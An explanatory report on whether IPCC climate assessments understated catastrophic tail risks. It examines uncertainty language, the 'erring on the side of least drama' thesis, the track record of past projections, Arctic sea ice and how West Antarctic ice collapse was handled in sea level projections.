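# Whether consensus climate assessments understated catastrophic tail risks

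## How climate assessments report uncertainty, and what understating a tail means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate change research for governments. Every five to seven years, its authors review published research and report the conclusions they agree on about how far the planet has warmed, how much further it may warm, what harm would follow and what could limit it. Governments use these reports as a main scientific input to international climate negotiations.

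Scientists and outside critics disagree about how the reports handle the worst outcomes. Some think the IPCC understates them, partly because scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones, a habit these critics call "erring on the side of least drama." Others complain that the reports gave too much weight to a scenario with implausibly high emissions. Both complaints can be true because they concern different parts of the reports. Similar questions arise when governments ask experts for a joint report on other dangers, including artificial intelligence.

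### Who writes the reports and who approves them

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and it has 195 member states, according to the IPCC (2026). Its volunteer authors work in three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways of cutting emissions. Each group writes a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers, and a Synthesis Report then combines the three. The Sixth Assessment Report ended with its synthesis in March 2023. Experts commented on the first draft of the Seventh's physical science volume between August and October 2026, but the Seventh still has no agreed publication dates. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments failed at six in-person meetings in a row to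 agree on both a budget and a timetable, then settled the 2027 budget online in December and put off the timetable again.

Under the procedures that the IPCC (2011) adopted in Kampala, the leaders of each working group choose authors mainly from lists that governments and participating organisations supply, aiming for a range of views, regions and experience. The authors draw on published literature, most of it peer-reviewed, and must justify using any unpublished material. They must also identify competing views that have significant scientific support. The rules therefore allow a chapter to include a minority position on, say, the stability of an ice sheet, rather than only what everyone accepts.

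Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and on a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, and governments comment once more on the Summary before they meet. The Sixth Assessment received 206,478 comments, 78,007 of them on the Working Group I report, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). Authors answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies, so a historian can often find out whether anyone raised a neglected danger and how the authors responded.

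Assessments also have a cutoff date for evidence. The *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 2021 physical science volume covers papers that journals had accepted by 31 January of that year. The volume could not have used later findings, so it is unfair to fault it for missing them.

According to a second IPCC factsheet (2024), governments "approve" the Summary line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, but only "accept" the full report. Acceptance means they consider the report comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not gone through it line by line. After acceptance, authors may change the chapters only to correct minor points or to keep them consistent with the Summary.

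De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* draws on observation of plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022 to describe how governments approve a sentence. A session usually lasts a week. The chair opens a sentence for discussion, delegates ask for changes, and the authors defend the wording or offer another. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet with the authors in a huddle. If many do, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that also fails, the governments either delete the sentence or record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes.

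Delegates cannot easily rewrite a finding against the authors' will, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. According to De Pryck, most of their comments make the text clearer. But authors face strong pressure to compromise, and they sometimes censor themselves beforehand when they can see that a government will not accept a statement.

The carbon budget links warming to the total carbon dioxide that humanity has emitted. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea moved from journals into the IPCC, found that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among those who opposed the reference to cumulative emissions in September 2013.

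According to reports from the meeting, it was the last part of the Summary to be approved. The authors had expected trouble because they had read the review comments and heard rumours, but the finding stayed in.

Most of the disputes in these accounts are about responsibility and bargaining position. Besides the carbon budget, De Pryck describes fights over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and over a paragraph on the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. These disputes show that governments can weaken or remove inconvenient statements, but not that they have used that power to reduce estimates of catastrophic risk. The closest example in De Pryck's chapter is from the IPCC's early years, when observers recorded attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to emphasize the remaining uncertainties in order to delay action.

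### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors express uncertainty on two scales. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out both, and the Sixth Assessment kept them. The likelihood scale ties ordinary words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
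| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

Confidence describes how well a finding is supported, on a scale from very low to very high. Authors base it on both how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. For example, one can have very high confidence that a particular lottery ticket is exceptionally unlikely to win. Low confidence in a claim that an ice sheet will collapse this century means that the evidence is thin or conflicting; the chance of collapse might be small or large.

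Equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, shows how much a range can leave out. The 2021 Summary gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. By definition, up to about a third of the probability may lie outside the likely range, and up to a tenth outside the very likely range. The definitions don't specify how much of that probability lies on each side. If it were split evenly, the chance of a value above 4 °C could be as high as about one in six, and above 5 °C one in twenty. The Summary also assigns only medium confidence to the 5 °C limit, compared with high confidence for the 2 °C limit, so the dangerous end of the range is less certain.

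Each range for future warming also assumes a particular emissions scenario. For the last two decades of this century, the Summary gives a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C above the late nineteenth century under the highest emissions scenario, and 2.1 to 3.5 °C under an intermediate one. Working Group I did not assess how likely the scenarios were, so readers cannot work out the overall chance of, for example, 5 °C of warming from these figures.

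Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged assessment authors to describe the tails, with numbers where possible and in words otherwise, because improbable outcomes can have very large effects. They cautioned that groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an estimate before discussion begins. They also noted that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of the system.

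Other parts of their advice have the opposite effect. Authors should generally assign a probability to an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and should reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern. A dangerous but poorly understood process can therefore easily end up without a probability. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, also notes criticism that Fifth Assessment authors applied the scheme inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

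### What a tail contributes to risk

A tail is the far end of a probability distribution, where outcomes are unlikely and, in the cases considered here, very harmful. The simplest measure of its importance is expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its loss. An invented case with three outcomes illustrates this.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
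|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Bad | 9% | 5 | 0.45 |
| Catastrophic | 1% | 100 | 1.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.35 |

Leaving out the catastrophe removes only 1% of the probability but about 43% of the expected loss (1.00 of 2.35). An assessor who wrote that the loss would "very likely" be 1 would be using the IPCC's term correctly, but a reader who planned using only that sentence would miss about 62% of the expected loss.

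Calculating an expected loss requires probabilities, and for some climate outcomes nobody has good ones. The IPCC uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible results. Suppose experts could say only that the probability of the catastrophe in the table was between 0.1% and 5%, with the probability of the mild outcome adjusted to keep the total at 100%. The expected loss would then be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6.3, and nearly all of that range would come from the catastrophe, the outcome they understood least.

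The IPCC defines risk broadly, as the potential for adverse consequences, and treats probability times loss as a special case. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), most of whose authors have also written for the IPCC, traces how that view took hold. It also reviews critics who find that IPCC authors still give too much attention to averages and too little to tails, and who object to probabilities that the evidence cannot support. A single number can hardly address both criticisms. For some outcomes, the Sixth Assessment responded with storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how an outcome could unfold, given without a probability.

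### Four meanings of "understated"

People who say the IPCC understated the danger may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

They may mean that the central projection was too low. In the invented case, the mild outcome would turn out to cause a loss of 2 instead of 1, which raises the expected loss to 3.25 without changing the catastrophic outcome. Researchers can check for this by comparing projections with measurements over enough years to average out natural swings, and by allowing for any difference between assumed and actual emissions. A record of low central projections would reveal a bias, but it would not show how fat the tail was.

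The claim that an assessment understated a tail may also mean that its upper bound was too low. The best estimate can be excellent even when the range around it is too narrow. In the example, if the chance of catastrophe were 3% instead of 1%, and the chance of the mild outcome were correspondingly lower, the expected loss would be 4.33, but the most probable result would stay the same. Testing this claim requires either checking many ranges to see whether outcomes fall outside them more often than the stated likelihoods allow, or comparing the assessment with what other careful methods, such as a formal survey of experts, concluded from the same literature.

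An assessment may also leave a dangerous process out of its numbers. The range can still be sound for the processes it covers, and any fault would then lie in what readers think it covers. Dropping the catastrophic row from the table gives 1.35, which is the correct sum for the two remaining rows. To support this charge, a critic has to read the conditions attached to the range, establish whether the assessment disclosed the gap where a policymaker would see it, and ask whether the science of the time could have supported any figure.

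Finally, the authors may have assessed extreme outcomes properly, with no wrong numbers, but given them little space. Counting pages or mentions can test for this, but only with a standard for how much space an outcome deserves. The catastrophe in the table merits 1% of the text if space is allotted by probability, and 43% if it is allotted by expected loss. Placement matters too, since far more people read the Summary than the chapters. The complaint about an implausible emissions scenario is partly the opposite charge, that an unlikely outcome gets too much space. A single report could devote too many pages to an unlikely emissions path and too few to an unlikely response of the ice.

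A single event cannot refute a small probability. Suppose an assessment gives some collapse a 1% chance and its critics give it 20%. If the collapse happens, the odds shift twentyfold towards the critics. That is strong evidence, but the assessors may still have read their own evidence correctly, since events with a 1% chance do occur. If it does not happen, the odds shift towards the assessors by a factor of only 1.24 (99% divided by 80%), so a few decades without a collapse would be weak support for their estimate. A long record would be better evidence. Among a hundred independent outcomes rated "very unlikely", about ten at most should happen, and thirty would strongly suggest that the ratings were too low. Climate assessments have no such record for catastrophes, because the outcomes are few, share causes, and in many cases concern the year 2100 or later. Critics and defenders therefore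 argue mainly from what the assessors could have known when they wrote and how they reported it.

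## The claim that scientists err on the side of least drama

Critics have no long record of catastrophes to check, so they have looked for bias in how the IPCC's older projections of gradual change turned out and in how scientists behave when a result looks alarming. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) combined the two in *Climate change prediction* and named the habit "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that it leads scientists to predict too little change, and suspected that it is stronger in groups writing an assessment than in scientists working alone.

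"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" responded to people who doubted human-caused warming and had, for two decades, called climate scientists alarmists who exaggerated to win attention and funding.

### Hansen on scientific reticence

James Hansen, a climate modeller then at NASA, had complained six years earlier that scientists were too cautious. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he recalls testifying in a lawsuit that car manufacturers brought against California's air regulator. He had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen could not immediately do so, though he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

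Hansen's explanation was that scientists benefit professionally from caution. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative than he did. Hansen also thought that scientists who played down the danger had more success getting research money. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his own group after it published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. He added that journals more readily accept papers that make cautious claims and include many caveats.

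Hansen admitted that all this was subjective and that he could not see how to prove it. His best evidence comes from a conference in Amherst in the late 1980s, held after he had told Congress that human activity was already causing strong warming. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the greenhouse warming was probably there. That belief was right, but it bothered them that a colleague was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say publicly themselves.

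The courtroom story is weaker evidence of reticence. Glaciologists may have kept quiet because they were reticent, or because they were worried about the ice but did not accept Hansen's extreme numbers. He said that sea level would almost certainly rise several metres within about a century if emissions kept growing. As an illustration, he supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade. Over nine decades, that adds up to 511 cm, or about 5 metres, though he conceded that he could not prove the doubling time. A news story on BioEd Online reported that his outspokenness had dismayed other scientists, who saw it as impatience with the caution inherent in science.

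Hansen wrote that reticence was fine for the IPCC, because the panel's care made its conclusions authoritative. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to write a separate, plain-language report on the ice sheets. Brysse and colleagues were more critical of reticence, which they thought distorted the assessments themselves.

### How earlier projections turned out

To show this, they collected comparisons that others had already made between IPCC projections and later measurements. Their strongest example is sea level. Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues (2007), in *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections*, checked the IPCC's 2001 report, whose projections start in 1990. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, against a best estimate of less than 2 mm. The central projection was therefore too low, but the measurements roughly followed the upper limit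 of the IPCC's range, which allowed for uncertainty about land ice. Rahmstorf and his co-authors, who included Hansen, cautioned that the period was short and that natural variability could explain much of the gap.

The gap persisted in later data. The Potsdam Institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)*, which run to 2010, still show sea level rising 3.3 mm a year, against a best estimate of 1.9 mm. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012), in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, again found sea level rising faster than the IPCC had projected, by about 60% according to a summary by the blogger dana1981 (2012).

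Temperature, by contrast, rose roughly as projected. In 2007, Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the world had warmed by 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range, and named natural variability as the first candidate explanation. Four more years of data supported that explanation. By 2010 the trend had fallen to between 0.17 and 0.19 °C per decade, near the centre of the projected range of 0.15 to 0.20 °C. Anyone who concluded in 2007 that temperature had been underestimated would have had to reverse that conclusion by 2011. Brysse and colleagues themselves list temperature among the things that scientists had mostly got right.

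The projections in the IPCC's first report, from 1990, were too high. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, compared the first four assessments with observations in a 2008 letter to a journal. As Brysse and colleagues summarise it, the world warmed less than the 1990 report had projected, but roughly in line with the next three reports taken together. Sea level rose faster than two of the three reports Pielke checked had forecast, but more slowly than the middle projection in the 1990 report. Pielke (2013) later calculated that, in the warmest of four temperature records, the warming rate from 1990 to 2012 was 47% of the rate projected in 1990, 91% of the 1995 rate and 80% of the 2001 rate. Observations from those years hardly test the 2007 report because, as Pielke (2008) pointed out in *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007*, its forecasts began in 2000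 and so included years that scientists had already measured.

In *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2* (2008), Rahmstorf objected that Pielke had drawn the IPCC's projections as single lines, without their published uncertainty ranges. He also pointed out that the 1990 scenario covered only greenhouse gases and left out aerosols, the airborne particles that on balance cool the planet. The scenario therefore didn't match actual conditions, and measurements could not refute it. These are fair points, but the same standard should apply to the 2001 sea level projection, which also roughly passes if measurements only have to stay within its stated range.

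The other two comparisons add less evidence than they seem to. A US National Research Council committee wrote in *Restructuring Federal Climate Research* (2009) that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative". The remark appears in the introduction to a report about research priorities, and its evidence on temperature and sea level is the 2007 paper by Rahmstorf and colleagues. The committee added some cases of its own, including Chinese emissions, which one inventory found had grown by 10 to 11% a year instead of the assumed 3 to 4%. But it took the errors as a sign of how uncertain such projections are, and did not suggest that scientists tend to err in one direction.

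The other comparison, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* (2009), was a review by climate scientists of research since the Fourth Assessment. It put sea level rise about 80% above past IPCC projections. It also reported that rain in wet regions was intensifying faster than predicted, and that the upper ocean had taken up 50% more heat than earlier calculations implied. Brysse and colleagues called this an independent analysis by a different group, though they acknowledged that its data overlapped with the 2007 paper's. Rahmstorf was an author of both, and said in the review's joint media release (2009) that "we have underestimated the climate crisis in the past". The findings on ocean heat and sea level are also linked, because warmer water expands and raises the sea.

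The four comparisons therefore amount to perhaps two independent checks of the record, and one of those, Pielke's, is mixed. Brysse and colleagues also discuss hurricanes, on which the IPCC's claims were close to a later expert group's and in one respect slightly stronger. They mention thawing permafrost as well, because the projections had left out the greenhouse gases it could release.

The panel's best-known error overstated the danger. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the panel, in its Fourth Assessment, rated it "very likely" that Himalayan glaciers would melt away by 2035, about three centuries too early. The error appeared in the volume on impacts, whereas Brysse and colleagues were mainly concerned with the volume on physical science. Still, it shows that an alarming claim could get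 through review with far too little evidence.

### Arctic sea ice since the 2012 record

Arctic sea ice was the most vivid example on the list. At its yearly low in September 2007, the ice covered far less of the ocean than in any earlier year of the satellite record. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* said that the ice was retreating much faster than in any of the climate models behind the Fourth Assessment. A new record low followed in 2012, early enough for Brysse and colleagues to mention it.

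No later summer has broken that record. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found no statistically significant decline in September ice between 2005 and 2024. Depending on the dataset, the ice shrank by 0.29 or 0.35 million square kilometres per decade, four to five times more slowly than in the fastest 20-year period, 1993 to 2012. The 2026 minimum, reached on 12 September according to NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026), fits the same pattern. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) ranks its extent of 4.60 million square kilometres level with 2008, 2010 and 2025.

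England and colleagues then asked whether climate models could produce such a pause while greenhouse gases kept rising. They searched many runs of each model that differed only in their simulated natural variations, and found about a 20% chance of a pause like the observed one. Individual models ranged from 0 to about 40%. They also cite several studies that attribute at least half of the steep loss in the 2000s to natural variability. These models are newer than the ones behind the Fourth Assessment, so the result does not show that the older ones were accurate. But it suggests that the 2007 and 2012 comparisons covered a natural downswing in the ice, and that scientists who attributed the whole gap between models and observations to model error overstated that error.

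Arctic sea ice has not recovered during the pause. *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) reports that the 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all occurred in the last 20 years, and that the 2026 minimum was still almost 15% below that of any year before 2007. England and colleagues expect the long-term loss to resume. The pause could plausibly last another five to ten years, but it also raises the chance of unusually fast loss soon.

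Some scientists drew a more dramatic conclusion from the record lows and predicted an ice-free summer before 2020. England and colleagues say those predictions now look "overly alarmist". Anyone who had corrected for a supposed bias towards mildness by adopting the most alarming forecast would have been wrong.

### The ozone warning of 1992

If scientists do lean towards caution, one reason may be what happens to those who raise an alarm. Between 2008 and 2011, Brysse interviewed ozone scientists and O'Reilly interviewed scientists who studied the West Antarctic ice sheet. Brysse, O'Reilly and their co-authors use these interviews and published accounts to describe a warning that seemed to fail.

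In January 1992, a NASA research campaign found very high levels of chlorine monoxide in the Arctic stratosphere, a sign that severe ozone loss could follow once sunlight returned. On 3 February the agency warned in a press release that a major ozone hole, like the one over Antarctica, could open that spring. But the late winter was warmer than expected. Some of the key reactions take place on cloud particles that form only in extreme cold, and there were too few of these particles for a hole to appear.

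The conservative press attacked NASA. A *Washington Times* editorial accused people at the agency of wanting to create a panic for ideological reasons, and a *Wall Street Journal* reporter called the affair another blow to NASA's credibility. A scientist at NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, hinted at "Chicken Little research". An unnamed NASA spokesman then said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had a complete story.

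But the chemistry behind NASA's warning of an Arctic ozone hole was sound. A hole comparable to those of some Antarctic years did open in the unusually long, cold winter of 2010–11. One mild winter did not prove the warning wrong, because NASA had said only that a hole could develop. An agency that waits for complete evidence will often have to wait until the damage has occurred.

The interviews suggest that ozone researchers remembered the lesson. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse in 2009 that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle". He also said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios had been worse than the published figures. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to the Second and Third Assessments, thought that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He blamed this partly on the industry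 attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

If Shanklin is right, central projections were milder than scientists privately expected, whereas Harris was talking about the tails. Both remarks are valuable because they come from insiders, but they are only two people's recollections, and private guesses can also be wrong. In 2009, soon after the first record low, many private guesses about Arctic ice would have been too pessimistic.

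### Why scientists might lean towards caution

Brysse and colleagues think this tendency comes mainly from the values of science. Scientists prize objectivity, restraint and what the sociologist Robert Merton called organised scepticism. A forecast of several metres of sea level rise stirs emotion, which feels out of place in scientific work. Someone who makes such a forecast risks losing the respect of colleagues, on which a scientific career depends. Women might be penalised more for seeming emotional, though the paper raises this only as a question for research.

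Brysse and colleagues use the extinction of the dinosaurs to argue that scientists can err on the side of least drama without political pressure. In the 1980s and 1990s, many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or party had a stake in the answer. One opponent, Anthony Hallam, found it more intuitively satisfying to look for familiar causes. Another palaeontologist, Dale Russell, thought that his colleagues preferred the least astonishing explanation. Brysse and colleagues trace this attitude to nineteenth-century geologists, who came to favour slow change over catastrophes, partly because catastrophes seemed too much like miracles. The example is suggestive, but the meteorite theory was new as well as dramatic. Scientists put the burden of proof on anyone with a new idea, even a dull one, so the example cannot show that palaeontologists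 demanded more evidence because the theory was dramatic.

Fear of crying wolf is a second cause. In 2007, Hansen wrote of scientists who stay in a comfort zone where they need not worry about being slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues reply that fear of error alone would make people as wary of guessing too low as of guessing too high. Scientists would lean in one direction only if one kind of error hurt more. Hansen argues in a later book that they feel the fear of crying wolf more immediately than the fear of fiddling while Rome burns. Timing probably matters, because critics can expose a false alarm about an ozone hole within weeks, while a scientist who underrates the danger from an ice sheet may not live to see the mistake.

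Standard statistical practice reflects a similar preference. Researchers usually report an effect only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal less than 5% of the time. This limits false alarms (type 1 errors) but causes them to miss more real effects (type 2 errors). If a test catches half of 100 real dangers and raises a false alarm for 5% of 100 imaginary ones, it misses 50 real dangers and reports 5 imaginary ones. Whether that trade-off is sensible depends on how much harm each error does. For a flood defence, missing a real danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm.

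This explains why scientists might be slow to announce that a danger exists, but not why they would underestimate its size. When data are noisy, chance has often exaggerated the effect in studies that clear a strict threshold. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledge that the IPCC treats uncertainty with more nuance than a pass-or-fail test.

Brysse and colleagues also cite anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier estimate. If early studies put climate sensitivity at 3 °C, scientists will keep that figure until there is strong evidence against it, and may discount model runs that give much higher values. However, anchoring also makes scientists slow to lower an estimate, so it can make estimates too low only if the first ones were too low. The economist Ross Garnaut had suggested that scientists dislike straying far from their colleagues' average. Brysse and colleagues reject this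 as a full explanation because it would discourage unusually low estimates as well as unusually high ones.

Freudenburg and Muselli argued in 2010 that political attacks, especially in the United States, had pushed scientists into positions milder than their evidence warranted. Brysse and colleagues accept this only as a contributing factor, because the IPCC is international and the pattern seems older than many of the attacks. They think outside pressure has the most effect when it reinforces scientists' own instincts. They also say they know of no comparable attacks on scientists by environmentalists or the political left for being too undramatic. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call the influence of outside attacks "seepage" and regard it as perhaps the main reason the IPCC's physical science reports are cautious.

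### Consensus and cautious wording

The last cause is the need to agree. Brysse and colleagues cite Anthony Patt's 1999 study, among others, for the observation that consensus processes tend to obscure extreme outcomes and outlying views. For example, one expert might consider a sea level rise of 20 to 60 cm plausible, another 30 to 80 cm, and a third 40 to 200 cm. If they publish only what all three accept, the range is 40 to 60 cm, and the possibility of 2 metres disappears even though nobody has refuted it.

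In this example, the low end, 20 cm, also drops out. Brysse and colleagues believe that real groups cut more from the dramatic end. They cite the decision to leave future changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets out of the Fourth Assessment's sea level range, and they describe refusing to give an estimate as perhaps the ultimate form of under-prediction. But even a group that trimmed both ends equally would understate the risk, because most of the harm lies at the high end.

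*The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Oppenheimer and three co-authors, had already argued that once the basic science was generally accepted, policymakers also needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. The four people who wrote the least-drama paper returned to the theme in *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book written with three colleagues about assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The book covers more cases, but since the same people wrote it, it is not an independent check on their thesis.

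Herrando-Pérez and colleagues tried to measure caution directly by counting the confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment, 3,191 in all. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", the loosest terms in common use. Average confidence was 3.3 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They conclude that the tone is remarkably conservative.

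A count like this cannot distinguish timid wording from accurate wording. If the evidence on a question is middling, "medium confidence" is the right thing to write. The paper itself attributes much of the pattern to the complexity of the climate and to the IPCC's guidance, under which authors are to describe the tails and may state well-established facts without a qualifier. A report that added ten careful, low-confidence statements about ice-sheet collapse would score as more timid, even though it would give readers more information about catastrophe.

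They observe that when IPCC authors give a range, it is most often the "likely" one, including for some of the most important quantities in the volume, such as climate sensitivity, future temperature and sea level. A planner who treats the upper end of a "likely" range as a near-worst case will be underprepared for the tail, even if every number is correct.

### From average projections to tails

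Scientists are still accused of reticence. Spratt (2025) took up Hansen's phrase in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* Spratt had earlier co-written the report *What Lies Beneath: The Understatement of Existential Risks*. The article cites Hansen, Mercer and the least-drama paper alongside newer research on a collapse of the Atlantic circulation and on catastrophic warming. This shifts the dispute from whether the sea rises by 2 or 3 mm a year to tail risks.

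The record since 2007 is the best reply to a general charge of understatement. Temperature returned to the middle of the projections, Arctic ice stopped setting record lows, and the dramatic forecasts of an ice-free summer failed. But both the charge and this reply rest mostly on central projections, which are a poor guide to tails. Suppose an assessment gives a best estimate of 3 for some quantity, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a value above 5 is then 2.3%. If the best estimate should have been 3.5, the chance is 6.7%. If the best estimate is right but the standard deviation should have been 1.5, the chance is 9.1%, and checking the central projections would not reveal the error.

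Brysse and colleagues did not test whether the bias appears when scientists evaluate "fat tails", meaning distributions in which extreme outcomes are more probable than under a bell curve. They left that question to later research. They also allowed for other explanations of the low projections. For example, forecasts may keep lagging behind events in a system that changes at an accelerating pace, even if nobody shies away from drama. Forecasters can also leave out a process because they do not yet know how to model it.

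To separate bias from ignorance, researchers would need to know what assessment authors believed before they began to negotiate. The IPCC's guidance suggests that authors write down their estimates before discussion. If the IPCC kept those estimates, anyone could compare them with the published range to see whether Shanklin was right, and whether the high estimates disappeared more often than the low ones.

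## West Antarctic ice and sea level projections since 2007

In 2007 the IPCC's Fourth Assessment projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the ice sheets' flow into the ocean, although glaciologists had already observed some. This is the critics' strongest case, because the omitted process could raise the sea the most. The materials scientist Johannes Weertman called the West Antarctic ice sheet "glaciology's grand unsolved problem" in 1976, according to Anthropology News. That ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

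### How the ice could collapse

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on bedrock far below sea level, and in many places the bed slopes downwards inland. Near the coast, the ice thins until it lifts off the bed at the grounding line and floats as an ice shelf. The shelf already displaces water, so losing it barely raises sea level. But it presses against islands and the sides of its bay, which holds back the glaciers behind it.

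John Mercer, whose 1978 warning Hansen remembered, thought the danger lay in losing the ice shelves. According to the campaign blog Climate Code Red (2017), he expected warming beyond a critical level to destroy them all, and then the ice resting below sea level. Once this began, most of the ice sheet could be gone within a century.

Glaciologists now call this process marine ice sheet instability. Warm seawater melts the floating ice shelf from below, so the shelf holds the glacier back less. The glacier speeds up, thins and floats off its bed, which moves the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, inland. The bed is deeper there, so the ice is thicker and flows out faster. In 2007, the mathematician Christian Schoof found that in an idealised glacier without a shelf, outflow rises with nearly the fifth power of thickness, so ice that is 10% thicker drains about 57% faster. Snowfall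 upstream cannot make up for such a loss, so the grounding line keeps retreating even if the water gets no warmer. It stops only where the bed rises or a shelf holds the glacier back enough.

It is unclear how close West Antarctica is to the point where ice retreat becomes irreversible. Hulbe and Ohneiser (2017) note in *Is the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet inevitable?* that models still differ on when this happens.

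Marine ice cliff instability is a separate and more disputed idea. The proposed process starts when surface meltwater runs into crevasses and splits ice shelves apart. If a shelf disappears quickly, the glacier ends in a bare cliff, and a cliff more than about 100 metres above the water may break under its own weight. For ice that is close to floating, this height corresponds to a front roughly 900 metres thick. If the ice behind is thicker, the next cliff is taller and breaks too, and the coast could retreat much faster than flow alone allows. The glaciologist Mauri Pelto complained in a Science Feedback review that a magazine article about this danger ignored how unusual the mechanism is today along the coasts of Antarctica and Greenland.

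### Four options in 2007

The IPCC had long relied on computer models of whole ice sheets, which were built for changes over tens of thousands of years. In the decade before the Fourth Assessment, parts of West Antarctica changed much faster than was possible in those models. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated in about a month, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The models could not reproduce the collapse or its effect on the glaciers. Some experts thought the decade's changes were short-term variability, but many who studied West Antarctica changed their minds about its future.

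Brysse and colleagues describe four ways in which the authors could have responded. They could have used the models anyway and attached warnings. They considered publishing several rough estimates made by simpler methods, with comments on how credible each was, but the literature on such estimates was only just emerging and had not yet passed peer review. They also considered presenting their range as a probable lower bound, since it made no allowance for faster ice flow. They chose the fourth option, which was to add up what they could calculate reasonably well (the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers and of the ice sheets' surfaces) and assume that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate.

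That assumption added only 3.5 cm over 110 years, because the IPCC put the recent acceleration at 0.32 mm a year in the underlying chapter. The published range also included the extra snow that a warmer climate should drop on Antarctica, which would add ice and lower the sea, but it left out the process that might make the ice sheet shrink quickly.

The Summary for Policymakers of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) labelled its sea level projections "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text below the table adds that if the flow grew in step with global temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, lifting the highest figure from 0.59 to as much as 0.79 metres. It says that larger values were possible, but that the process was too poorly understood to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

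*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) compiles a database of 74 studies published since 1983, including the IPCC's own, and shows how the 2007 range compares with others.

| Assessment | Rise by late this century | What the range covers | Faster ice flow in West Antarctica |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 0.31–1.1 m | Extremes across scenarios | Left out; ice sheets assumed stable |
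| Third (2001) | 0.09–0.88 m | Extremes across scenarios | Left out; major loss thought very unlikely |
| Fourth (2007) | 0.18–0.59 m | 5th to 95th percentile across scenarios | Held at the recent rate |
| Fifth (2013) | 0.26–0.82 m | At least 66% probability, across scenarios | Partly included |

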